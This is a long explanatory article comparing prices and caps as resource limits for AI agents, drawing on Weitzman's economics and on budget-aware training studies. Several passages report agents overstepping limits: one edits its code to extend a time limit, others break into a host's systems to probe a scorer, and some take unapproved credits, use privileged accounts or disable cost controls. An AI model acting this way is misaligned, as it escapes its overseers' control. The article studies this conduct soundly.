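When many rounds remain, a low budget instead makes the agent favour safe actions, even when they earn less on average, because it would lose all its future rewards if it ran out. With a large enough budget, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

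The researchers also put a version of this problem to five language models. Each started with $1 and chose between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final total of about $6.88, and starting with silver gives $6.50. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The two non-reasoning models chose silver. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver.

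Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this test as an illustration and don't claim statistical significance. Their theory also fits an agent that trades from an account better than an agent with a fixed token allowance, because good results don't usually replenish tokens. Still, an agent about to be cut off may lose little of its own score by trying something risky.

### Cases involving actual agents

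There is some direct evidence of agents trying to relax a limit. Sakana AI described one case in its 2024 announcement of The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one run, the experiments took too long and hit a time limit. Instead of making its code faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Changing the binding limit was probably easier than speeding up the experiments.

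The case is weak evidence of a general drive to gain resources. The time limit appears to have been in the experiment script that the system had instructions to modify, and the released prompts contain no rule against changing the limit. Sakana AI suggests isolating the system's working environment to prevent such problems.

Better-known incidents from 2026 concerned access rather than budgets. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

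Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested resource limits more directly. They gave ten language models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is running short of budget. The agent can reduce the service's use and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent needs graphics chips for a training job before a deadline. It can request a larger quota or use a higher-privilege account that isn't assigned to it. In a third, a cost control is about to stop a training run. The agent can save its work and ask for more time, or disable the control.

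Across all seven tasks, the models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. The total includes tasks that don't involve budgets and some runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so it doesn't measure how often agents break resource limits.

Blocking the official procedure so that the agent couldn't finish the task that way had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points over the matching baseline. This fits the argument that a limit gives an agent reason to seek more room when the limit stands in the way of the task. It is also a reason to keep a working way for agents to request extensions, despite the risk of softening the budget.

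Telling the models that success was critical did not produce a comparable increase. On the simple theory, the motive to evade a cap should grow in proportion to the stakes, so this result counts somewhat against applying the theory directly to current models. But telling a model that a task is critical may not make it value finishing the task more, and the experiment didn't measure whether it did.

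## Choosing between a price and a cap under uncertainty

A designer who knew how useful a resource would be on every task could set either a price or a cap to suit each one. Usually, though, the designer has to choose one setting for many tasks, and only the agent learns, after it starts a task, how much an extra unit would help. A price and a cap that lead to the same resource use on the average task will then lead to different use on most others, so the designer has to judge which will keep use closer to the right amount.

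### A regulator who cannot see the firm's costs

Martin Weitzman asked the same question about regulating firms in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator wants cleaner air but doesn't know what cleaning it will cost the firm. It must set either a price per unit or a quantity in advance, and the firm, which knows its costs better, then responds. With full information the choice wouldn't matter, so any advantage of one over the other must come from the regulator's uncertainty. Pizer writes in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) that a price fixes the marginal cost and leaves the quantity uncertain, while setting a quantity does the reverse.

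For an AI agent, the hidden fact is how useful resources will be on the task at hand. In the running example, let the benefit be

(12 + θ)*c* − *bc*²/2,

where the agent sees θ before it chooses and the designer doesn't. On average θ is zero, and its variance is σ². The number *b* measures how fast the gains from extra units shrink, and *b* = 2 gives back the familiar 12*c* − *c*² when θ is zero. Harm to other people is *hc*²/2, where *h* measures how fast the harm from each extra unit grows. So far *h* has been 1.

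The designer chooses between a price of 4 per unit and a fixed use of 4 units, either of which is right when θ is zero. Suppose θ is 2 on half the tasks and −2 on the other half.

| | Best use | Use at a price of 4 | Net total at a price of 4 | Net total at exactly 4 units | Best possible net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand (θ = 2) | 4.67 | 5 | 32.5 | 32 | 32.67 |
| Low demand (θ = −2) | 3.33 | 3 | 16.5 | 16 | 16.67 |
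| Average | 4 | 4 | 24.5 | 24 | 24.67 |

Under the price, the agent moves by a whole unit when two thirds of a unit would be best, because it ignores that harm grows as it uses more. Under the fixed quantity, it doesn't move at all. The price is off by a third of a unit and the fixed quantity by two thirds, so the price does better by 0.5.

The general result follows from comparing these errors. The best use changes by θ/(*b* + *h*), while the agent's use changes by θ/*b* under the price and by nothing under the fixed quantity. Subtracting shows that the error under the price is always *h*/*b* times the size of the error under the fixed quantity. The loss from an error of size *e* is (*b* + *h*)*e*²/2, so the expected losses are *h*²σ²/(2*b*²(*b* + *h*)) for the price and σ²/(2(*b* + *h*)) for the quantity. The expected advantage of the price is the difference between them:

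σ²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²).

With *b* = 2 and *h* = 1, this is σ²/8, which equals 0.5 when θ is 2 or −2. Weitzman derived the same formula in his own notation, as an approximation near the chosen quantity.

### Why steep harm favours the cap

If harm rises four times as fast (*h* = 4), the best average use falls to 2 units and the matching price is 8. The advantage of the price over the cap becomes −σ²/4, which is −1 for the same two levels of demand, so the cap does better. At a price of 8, an agent with high demand uses 3 units, and the third unit adds 9 to the benefit and 10 to the harm. An agent with low demand uses 1 unit instead of 2, which reduces harm by 6 and benefit by 7.

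A flat price matches the harm of an extra unit at only one level of use. If that harm rises slowly with use, the match stays close when the agent uses a little more or less. If every unit did the same harm, so that *h* was zero, the price would be right at every level and the agent would make no error. But if the harm of an extra unit rises steeply, the price is soon far too low above that level and far too high below it. The extreme case is a threshold, such as a shared server that runs normally until its memory is full and then crashes. One of Weitzman's examples is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Climate policy is closer to the opposite case. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that a price on greenhouse gases yields several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

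The price also gives little control when *b* is small, because gains then shrink slowly and a small change in θ causes a large change in use. With *h* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the price does worse than the cap by σ², which is 4 in the example. For *h* = 1, the price's advantage is never more than σ²/8, whatever the value of *b*, but its disadvantage grows without limit as *b* approaches zero. Weitzman noticed the same asymmetry and thought that planners unsure of both slopes would often prefer quantities, to avoid very bad mistakes.

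The formula assumes that uncertainty adds the same amount to the value of every unit. Many tasks break this assumption because the stakes factor *k* multiplies the whole benefit. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* criticises the standard theory on this point and tests multiplicative errors instead. If *k* is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and *h* is 1, a price of 4 beats a fixed 4 units by only 0.22. A lower price of about 3.3 raises the advantage to 0.55, so the designer can no longer find the best price by looking at the harm on an average task.

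### Many agents and one supply

A company that runs many agents on shared machines cares about their total use, and high demand from one agent may coincide with low demand from another. Suppose *n* agents each have the benefit above, with independent values of θ, and each extra unit does harm equal to *h* times the average use per agent. The advantage of the price, per agent, is then

σ²(*b* − *h*/*n*)/(2*b*²).

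With *h* = 4, the price does worse than the cap by σ²/4 with one agent, equally well with two, and better by σ²/8 with four. With several agents, the price directs resources to those that need them most, while the total stays fairly steady. If the agents' demands have a positive correlation ρ, the term *h*/*n* becomes *h*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. In a very large fleet this is close to *h*ρ, so with *h* = 4 and *b* = 2 the price does better only if ρ is below one half. The correlation could easily be higher than that for copies of one model working on similar tasks.

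Weitzman proved the general version for many producers. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about fleets of AI agents: pricing a shared resource works better than ad hoc allocation when resources are costly or the agents are imperfectly correlated. This conclusion has little experimental support because earlier pre-registered tests were underpowered or limited by the models' abilities.

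A designer can also cap the total and let the agents trade shares of it. Weitzman credits this idea to the economist J. H. Dales. The total is then certain, and the agents with the greatest need can still get more. Weitzman doubted that internal prices were popular with the organisations that could use them. Ford and General Motors had tried them in a limited way about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning.

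### When high demand comes with high danger

The calculation so far keeps the harm curve fixed. Suppose instead that each unit does η more harm than expected, where η averages zero but varies from task to task. If η is uncorrelated with θ, it doesn't affect the comparison, because the agent's use doesn't vary with η under a price or a cap. If η and θ tend to rise together, an agent under a price uses more on tasks where each unit does more harm. This reduces the price's advantage by cov(θ, η)/*b*, where cov(θ, η) is the covariance, the average of θ times η.

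On shared machines this is quite likely. Before a deadline, an agent's extra work may be worth more, and so may the work of the people it slows down. Suppose η is 1 when θ is 2, and −1 when θ is −2. The covariance is then 2, which reduces the price's advantage by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. In the running example with *h* = 1, the cap does better if η rises by more than a quarter as much as θ. If an agent does its heaviest work overnight, when the machines are idle, the covariance would be negative and the case for a price would be stronger.

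Weitzman assumed that uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about benefits were independent, except in a footnote on correlation between them. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) made that correlation its main subject and challenged a view among environmental economists that uncertainty about the benefits of regulation was irrelevant to the choice between a price and a cap. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) finds that, in a climate model with persistent cost shocks, correlated shifts in the marginal cost and benefit curves matter as much as the curves' relative slopes.

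A designer may not know whether resource use is more dangerous when demand for it is higher. Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows the average harm per unit and how demand varies, but not which users do the harm. The regulator judges each policy by its worst case. Of all possible price schedules, the best is a ceiling with no charge below it. If heavier users are known to do less harm per unit, the best is a flat tax equal to the average harm.

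A version with two agents, whose benefits are 10*c* − *c*² and 14*c* − *c*², shows why. Harm averages 4 per unit, but both agents might cause 4 per unit, or one might cause 8 and the other none.

| Source of the harm | Net total per agent at a price of 4 | Net total per agent with a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The heavier user | 13 | 16 |
| Both equally | 17 | 16 |
| The lighter user | 21 | 16 |

At a price of 4, the agents use 3 and 5 units, so the result depends on which of them does the damage. With a cap of 4, they use the same amount, so the result is the same whichever agent does the damage. The cap has the better worst case. A designer who thought the three cases equally likely would still choose the price, because its average of 17 is better. Kang's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much weight the designer gives to the worst case.

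### When the agent is wrong about what it needs

Weitzman's firm knows its costs, so its response to a price contains real information. An agent's demand may contain much less, because the agent may misjudge how much another hour of computing will help, or may have learned to value something its designer doesn't. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the problem to an incomplete contract and argues that, although AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

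Suppose θ is entirely error. The true benefit is always 12*c* − *c*², but the agent acts as if it were higher or lower. At a price of 4 it still uses 5 or 3 units, and with *h* = 1 the net total is 22.5 both times, compared with 24 at 4 units. The expected loss is

(*b* + *h*)σ²/(2*b*²),

or 1.5 here. A cap of 4 avoids this loss, whatever the slopes, as long as the agent wants at least 4 units. Flexibility has no value when the information behind it is wrong.

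Real demand probably mixes need and error. If the two are independent, with variances *r*² and *e*², the advantage of the price is

[*r*²(*b* − *h*) − *e*²(*b* + *h*)]/(2*b*²).

In the running example this equals (*r*² − 3*e*²)/8. The price does better than the cap only if more than three quarters of the variation in the agent's demand reflects real differences between tasks. When *h* is above 2, the price does worse even with no error.

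A price is the better defence against a known tendency to ask for too much, while a cap is better against errors the designer can't predict. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies an agent that always wants 0.1 more than its principal would like, when the agent's preferred amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The principal cannot charge for use, and the best rule is a cap of 0.8 with free choice below it. An AI designer can charge for use. In Jia's model the agent loses the square of the gap between what it uses and what it wants, so a price of 0.2 per unit would lower its use by exactly 0.1 every time and give the principal the ideal result.

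A principal can also let the agent choose between fixed amounts instead of setting a single cap. If Jia's agent wants either 0.5 or 1, allowing it only 0.4 or 0.9 gives the principal the right result in both cases. No single cap can do that, because one high enough for the larger job leaves the smaller job unrestricted. A designer could offer an AI agent a small budget and a large one with nothing in between, but this works only if the agent has to use the whole budget or loses by leaving some unused. Jia also shows that a principal who knows only the average of what the agent wants gets a better worst case by drawing a cap at random, and telling the agent the cap before it chooses, than by setting any fixed cap.

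### Using a price and a cap together

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined a price with a cap. The agent gets an allowance and is charged a price for each unit beyond it. With the steep harm of *h* = 4, the best average use is 2 units, so suppose the allowance is 2 and the price of each extra unit is 9.33. With high demand, the agent uses an extra third of a unit, which is the right amount. With low demand, it uses exactly its allowance. The average net total is 12.17, compared with 12 under a fixed quantity of 2 and 11 under a price of 8. If the designer also credits the agent 6.67 for each unused unit, the agent with low demand leaves a third of a unit unused and the average rises to 12.33, the best possible.

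This charge is low enough that an agent with a good reason will exceed the limit, whereas the earlier penalties were meant to prevent any excess use.

A designer could go further and make the charge equal to the harm itself, here 2*c*², so that the agent would choose the best amount for every θ. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2002, as Kang recounts, that prices seem inferior only because economists restrict them to a flat rate. Weitzman admitted that he had no principled reason for considering just two instruments. He chose them because they were simple and familiar, and because an elaborate schedule is expensive to write and hard for a firm to understand. That last reason is weaker for software, since an objective can contain a curve as easily as a constant. But the designer has to know the harm curve, and a rate that rises with use gives the agent a reason to split its work among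 copies.

Neither design has a hard cap, so a large enough mistake can still cause great damage. Suppose the agent occasionally believes that θ is 16. At a price of 4, and with *h* = 1, it uses 12 units. If it is wrong, the net total is −72. Adding a hard cap of 5 would raise that total to 22.5, a gain of 94.5. If the agent is right, the cap would lower the total from 120 to 102.5, a loss of 17.5. The cap would not affect ordinary tasks, on which the agent uses 3 or 5 units. Adding it therefore raises the expected total if the agent is wrong in more than about 16% of the cases where it believes θ is 16.

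The cryptocurrency network Ethereum uses a price beneath a cap to ration computation. Each block of transactions has a target size and a maximum of twice the target. Ndiaye, in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls* (2024), describes how the minimum fee changes after every block:

new fee = old fee × (1 + (size − target)/(8 × target)).

A full block raises the fee by 12.5%, so six in a row roughly double it, and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. The fee adjusts itself like the price used earlier to find the shadow price of a budget, except that it changes by percentages and the maximum block size limits overuse while it adjusts. Bitcoin relies on a block limit alone and lets users bid for the space.

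Some of Ndiaye's criteria also apply to agents. A strong link between demand and cost favours the limit, as it does in the running example. Swings in the currency's value also favour the limit, because a fee fixed in the network's own tokens can become far too high or too low in dollars. A resource penalty has the same weakness if the scale of the agent's reward changes. Ndiaye also lists high uncertainty about demand as a reason to choose a price, which is right only when benefit is steeper than harm. In Weitzman's formula, more uncertainty increases the advantage of whichever option is better, so with *h* = 4 it makes the price worse relative to the limit.

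### How far the analogy holds

No published work seems to apply Weitzman's comparison to limits on individual AI agents. The nearest work applies related economics to other problems. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's token use as a constrained optimisation problem with a price per token. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers how to charge learning agents for the harm they do to others. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxes on AI use across the economy and discusses whether to base them on tokens or computation. The results above are therefore predictions from a theory about firms, and nobody appears to have tested them on agents.

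The theory applies only to an agent that responds to prices, and some evidence suggests that telling an agent about a price isn't enough to make it respond. Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance software company Ramp, showed coding agents a running count of what they had spent. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget, and their spending didn't noticeably change. Grading them on token efficiency made no visible difference either. When given a tool for requesting more budget, they didn't use it once in over 5,000 turns. This was a company's own test, not a controlled study of prices, and it is weak evidence about penalties applied during training. But an enforced cap limits spending even when an agent ignores its price.

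Weitzman also assumes that the regulator can monitor the firm accurately and that the firm obeys. Penalties and caps both give an agent some motive to evade them, which his formula leaves out. He does mention that a price requires measuring how much the firm produces, while a quantity may need only a pass-or-fail test, which can be much cheaper. Token counts are available for either purpose, so this difference matters mainly for resources that are hard to count, such as other people's attention.

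The quantity in his model is an exact quota, whereas a hard cap is only a ceiling. This makes no difference when θ is 2 or −2, because the agent always wants at least 5 units and so uses all 4 it is allowed. It matters when demand varies more, for example when θ is 6 or −6 and *h* = 1. A price of 4 then gives an average net total of 28.5, compared with 24 for exactly 4 units. Under a ceiling of 4, an agent with low demand uses only 3 units, and the average rises to 26.25. A ceiling of 6 gives 29.25, which is higher than the average under the price. It restricts only the agent with high demand, and 6 units is the right amount for that agent.

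That result depends largely on demand having only two levels. If θ is spread evenly between −6 and 6, the best ceiling is 4.5 units and gives 24.6, while the price gives 25.5 and an exact quota gives 24. A ceiling therefore recovers over a third of the price's advantage over a quota, so Weitzman's formula makes caps look somewhat worse than they are.

Finally, his regulator must keep the chosen instrument until the next revision. He says the comparison would be irrelevant if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. The designer of an agent that does a thousand similar tasks a day is much closer to that situation than a government is.

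While the designer is still learning, a price has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because the agent's response can reveal θ. At a price of 4 the agent uses 4 + θ/2 units, so if it uses 5, θ is 2, whereas an agent that stops at a cap of 4 shows only that it would have used at least that much. If θ stays the same from task to task, the designer can then set the ideal limit of 4.67 units, using either a price or a cap. This requires knowing *b*, which a single observation can't provide. *Dynamic aspects of effluent taxation under uncertainty* (1984) shows that a regulator in this position should balance caution against experiment, sometimes setting a charge partly to learn from the firm's response. An agent that expects its use today to determine its limit tomorrow may use extra units to make its needs look greater. If θ is different on every task, past tasks reveal only how widely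 it varies, and the designer still has to choose between a price and a cap before the next one.

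## What training with penalties and with cutoffs teaches a model

In Ramp Labs' tests, showing coding agents how much they had spent hardly changed their spending. Training can do more, because it changes the model. A developer can lower the reward for runs that use too much, or stop those runs at the limit and score the work done by then. In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford published a comparison of eleven training objectives, including both of these.

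### Training agents on stated budgets

The researchers trained two small versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps in which the agent carries out a user's request by writing Python code over many turns. The rest came from BabyAI, a text-based grid world of rooms, doors and objects.

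In AppWorld, the budget limited one of three resources: steps, calls to the apps, or tokens the agent generated, including its reasoning. In BabyAI, it limited turns. Each model was trained on one environment and one resource, but with budgets of many sizes. The prompt stated the total budget, and the environment reported what remained after every turn.

To choose realistic budgets, Lamb and colleagues measured how many steps and tokens a model used when trained only to succeed, then set budgets at six points between the 1st and 90th percentiles. For the larger model, the budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps, or 896 to 3,904 tokens. Almost every run of the success-only model therefore used more than the tightest budgets allowed.

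They then measured two things on new tasks. Success within budget is the share of runs that solve the task without overspending, which is the success rate a user would see if a hard cap ended any run that overspent. Natural compliance is the share of runs that finish within budget, whether or not they solve the task, when no cap is enforced.

### Ten ways to score a run

One of the eleven objectives gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, whatever the agent used. The other ten take the budget into account:

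- Trunc stops the run before any action that would exceed the budget, and scores the result at that point.
- Gate lets the run continue, but gives 0 to any run that goes over.
- Gate-Neg gives −1 to any run that goes over.
- Linear-Cost deducts half the fraction of the budget used, starting with the first step, up to a maximum of 1.
- Linear-Mag deducts nothing within budget, and then half the fraction by which the run exceeds it, up to 0.5.
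- Sigmoid, Sigmoid-Gate and Exp-Mag use smooth curves in place of straight lines or sudden drops.
- Rate deducts a learned price for going over at all, however far.
- Dual combines Rate's learned price, limited to 0.5, with Linear-Mag's deduction for the excess.

For a budget of 10 steps, the formulas give the following scores. The last column shows how many percentage points each method's success rate within budget fell below the best method's in the experiment, averaged over all budgets and settings.

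| Objective | Solved in 8 steps | Solved in 12 steps | Failed in 8 steps | Failed in 12 steps | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0.9 to 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 to −0.6 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 |
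| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 1 | Stopped at 10 | 0 | Stopped at 10 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 14.01 |

The ranges for Rate and Dual reflect their learned penalties. Each method learns a separate penalty for each budget size, with the goal of holding overspending at that size to 5% of runs. A single limit across all sizes would let an agent overspend on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Both methods also limit the penalty so that solving a task over budget never scores less than failing within it, which means they can't guarantee that overspending falls to 5%.

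### What the scores taught

The better objectives improved both success within budget and natural compliance over the untrained models and the model trained only to succeed. The untrained models solved 37% (9B) and 19% (4B) of AppWorld tasks within a generous budget of 36 steps. The success-only model did better, but its compliance was weak. It received the same budget messages as the others, so the messages alone were not enough to produce strong compliance.

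Linear-Cost is the closest of the ten to the constant penalty rate in the running example. It subtracts 0.05 per step when the budget is 10 and 0.02 when it is 25, so a larger budget means a smaller penalty per step. Gate applies no penalty up to the limit and then removes the entire reward. Yet their shortfalls are almost the same, at 3.75 points for Linear-Cost and 3.33 for Gate. A steady penalty and an all-or-nothing rule seem to have taught these models to use a budget about equally well.

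Gate-Neg generally produced the strongest natural compliance, but its success within budget was lower than Gate's. One reason may be that under Gate-Neg an agent should give up when its chance of finishing in time is below one half, whereas under Gate it should keep trying however small the chance, because giving up and overspending both score 0.

An agent that sees its remaining budget can postpone this decision, but not until the end, because the call that closes an AppWorld task also uses a step, and an agent with a token budget can't predict exactly how long its next turn will be. Lamb and colleagues likewise suspect that the heavy penalty makes the model hesitant near the limit.

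No method achieved perfect natural compliance at every budget. Runs that exceeded the budget under Gate and Gate-Neg generally did so by comparatively little, even though neither reward depends on the size of the excess.

Linear-Mag did worst by a wide margin, probably because its penalty is too small relative to the reward for solving the task. A run that solves the task with twice its budget still scores 0.5, while a failure within budget scores 0, so overspending is worthwhile whenever it turns a failure into a success. Sigmoid-Gate's penalty has the same general shape but starts twice as steeply, and its shortfall was about a quarter as large. It also had the best result at more individual budgets than any other method.

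Dual adds a learned penalty weight to Linear-Mag for each of the six budget sizes, so it has only six extra numbers to adjust. This reduced the shortfall from 14.01 points to 2.92. Neither part did well by itself, partly because of how training uses the scores.

For each task and budget, the model makes eight attempts. Training makes the text of attempts that score above the average of the eight more likely, and the text of those that score below it less likely. If all eight fail and go over budget, Rate gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Dual gives −0.1 for 12 steps and −0.4 for 18, before deducting a separate penalty for going over budget, so the model can still learn to exceed the budget by less. Once some attempts stay within budget, that penalty clearly widens the gap between their scores and those of the others.

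This can't be the whole explanation, however. Gate also gives eight overspent failures identical scores, and it came within half a point of Dual.

Differences that small may be due to chance. Most of the comparisons use one training run for each method and setting. Lamb and colleagues retrained two methods, Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate, with two new random seeds, which change the random choices made during training. The three versions of Linear-Mag differed by around ten points at middling budgets. The versions of Sigmoid-Gate differed by a few points and generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag at tight and middling budgets. The results are therefore good evidence that Linear-Mag is worse than Sigmoid-Gate on these tasks, but almost no evidence that Dual is better than Gate.

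### Why it helps to let a run go over budget

Neither Gate nor Trunc rewards what the agent achieves beyond the limit. But Gate lets the training run continue, and it did better than Trunc on all three of the paper's overall measures of success within budget.

Suppose the budget is 10 steps and two of the eight attempts solve the task in time. The other six are still unfinished at step 10. Under both methods, the two successes score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above average, and each unfinished attempt is 0.25 below.

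If an unsuccessful attempt would have lasted 16 steps, Gate makes the text of all 16 less likely. Trunc stops the attempt after 10, so training never discourages anything the model would have written afterwards. A model trained with Trunc also never sees the message that it has gone over budget. If a designer later removes the cutoff, the model has no practice at working beyond it.

That explains why Trunc might teach poor compliance, but the paper doesn't isolate why the later steps also improve success within budget, which depends only on what happens before the limit. The later steps may contain the same wasteful habits as the earlier ones, such as looking up the same information twice, so discouraging a habit at step 14 may also make it rarer at step 4.

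With some of the other rewards, the model learns more from a run that goes over the limit. Sigmoid-Gate scores 0.80 for solving the task in 12 steps and −0.20 for failing in 12, whereas Gate scores both runs 0. Under Sigmoid-Gate, the model can therefore still learn how to do the task from a late success. This is most useful early in training, when the model rarely succeeds in time.

Trunc is cheaper, since the developer doesn't pay to generate the extra steps. A developer with a fixed training budget could spend the savings on more runs, which might close some of the gap. The comparison didn't test this, because it gave each method the same number of training updates.

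### Doing more in each step

Under a step budget, a block of code counts as one step however many apps it calls. The prompt included this rule and advice to combine calls that didn't depend on one another. With a budget of 10 steps, 9B models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step in the runs they completed within budget. With 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6. The success-only model made around one call per step, whatever the budget.

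Training for success alone may have taught the model to stop combining calls in a single step. With a budget of 15, the untrained model averaged 1.45 calls per step, while the model trained only for success averaged 1.03. These averages cover only runs that finished within budget, which may not be typical runs for models that often failed to.

Combining calls in one block fits the incentive because it saves turns, which the budget counts. It doesn't reduce the number of calls, and whether it saves anything else depends on the task. In BabyAI, combining moves has a drawback because the agent sees nothing between the moves in a block. One 9B model with a budget of seven turns planned a route, sent all seven moves to the second of two doors in one turn, and finished in four turns. A wrong guess about the layout could have wasted that turn.

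The number of calls was harder to reduce. Models with step and token budgets generally used more when the budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. Models with call budgets made many more calls on harder tasks, but the size of the budget made comparatively little difference. Many AppWorld tasks may need a certain number of calls, which would leave training little to reduce.

The trained models also adapted to step budgets outside the range used in training, as small as 4 and as large as 36. The better ones generally kept their advantage on a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. Without retraining, they also kept it on ASTRA, a separate test with over 3,000 personal-assistant scenarios, although ASTRA was adapted to use the same Python interface.

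All of this evidence comes from simulations with two sizes of one small model. Each model managed one resource at a time, and its total budget never changed during a run. Every prompt also included advice on saving the resource, so the experiments can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the advice. A business agent that has to balance tokens against money while its manager revises the budget would be a harder test.

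### Penalties on the length of a single answer

Developers also use penalties and cutoffs to shorten the reasoning a model writes before answering a single question. There, the model only has to decide how much to write, which is simpler than dividing a budget among many actions, as an agent must.

One such penalty comes from DAPO, a training method for mathematical reasoning. As Lamb and colleagues describe it, the penalty is zero up to a threshold somewhat below the maximum length, then grows steadily to 1 at the maximum. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a threshold of 8,000, a 9,000-token answer would lose 0.5. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1 before the deduction, so this answer would score 0.5 if correct, still far more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

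Linear-Mag adapts DAPO's penalty but starts the deduction only when an answer reaches the budget, whereas DAPO's deduction is already at its full size when an answer reaches the maximum length. Linear-Mag's poor results are therefore weak evidence against DAPO's original penalty.

In training, a cutoff is a kind of penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) writes the reward as a correctness term plus a weighted length term, and shows that truncation is a special case of this formula. An answer that runs past the limit loses the reward it might have earned, and the model learns from that missing reward, even though software enforces the limit from outside.

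Earlier attempts to shorten answers by truncating them often made models less accurate. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the training procedure rather than the cutoff. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, giving no reward to any answer over the length limit, and found three problems.

Tight limits made the scores noisier. The standard procedure divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores among answers to the same question. With only 16 answers per question, that spread is a rough estimate, and cutoffs made it less reliable. Estimating the spread from the whole batch of questions instead improved accuracy on a mathematics competition test by about 3%, with answers of similar length.

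The model also stopped exploring. Training normally limits how much one update can change the probability of a word, and this limit often affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. Allowing larger increases in probability preserved these words.

Finally, many questions taught the model nothing because all 16 of its answers got the same score. At the start of training, every answer scored zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because all of them were too long. Later, the model could answer about 40% of the questions correctly every time. These were mostly easy questions with short answers, and as a result the model became too brief, settling at about 2,000 tokens when the limit was 4,000. The fix was to discard questions with identical scores and draw new ones until the batch was full.

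With all three changes, the model's answers became over 70% shorter without losing accuracy. When Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to more elaborate length penalties, the penalties shifted the balance between accuracy and length, but none achieved a better combination of the two.

This seems to conflict with Trunc's weak results on agent tasks, but the two studies used different tasks, and Lamb and colleagues' procedure contained only some of these remedies. It didn't divide by the spread, and it discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, but it kept the ordinary limit on changes to a word's probability. Trunc might have done better with all of the remedies. In the theory of caps, an agent that maximises its benefit uses everything a binding cap allows, but the 2,000-token result shows that a model trained under a cutoff may learn to use half.

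A developer can also make the length penalty's weight adjust automatically, as Rate and Dual do for overspending. *LACONIC* (2026) applies this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. In training, the average answer length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it, without anyone tuning the weight by hand.

Average length stayed less close to the budget on test questions. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on one set of mathematics problems and 3,976 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The length penalty had been set to keep the average near 2,000 on the training questions. A user who asks only competition questions would get answers about twice that long, and would need a cutoff or a new penalty to prevent it.

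### In larger models

Developers of much larger models use similar rewards. The model behind Gate-Neg, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as the larger Qwen3.5 model. According to Lamb and colleagues, its developers trained an expert model for each level of effort, using rewards with a sudden step, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Kimi (2026) launched the model with maximum effort as the default and planned to add low- and high-effort modes later.

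In this arrangement, the user chooses an effort level instead of stating a number of tokens or steps. Lamb and colleagues wanted one model to respond to any number in its prompt, so success with either approach doesn't guarantee success with the other. They also compared Gate-Neg with its alternatives only on the small models.

Developers also differ in how they treat failed runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open models, lists penalties for tool calls in the training of three specialised models. The penalty applies to every run for knowledge work, but only to correct runs for web search and general tool use.

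When every run is penalized for resource use, a failed run gets a better score the fewer resources it uses. Under Linear-Cost, for example, attempting a task that needs the whole budget incurs a penalty of 0.5, so an agent with less than a one-half chance of success does better by stopping at once. If failed runs carry no penalty, the agent loses nothing by trying a hard task, but it also has no reason to stop once the task is hopeless. A search agent could make hundreds of useless calls before giving up.

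### From reward to goal

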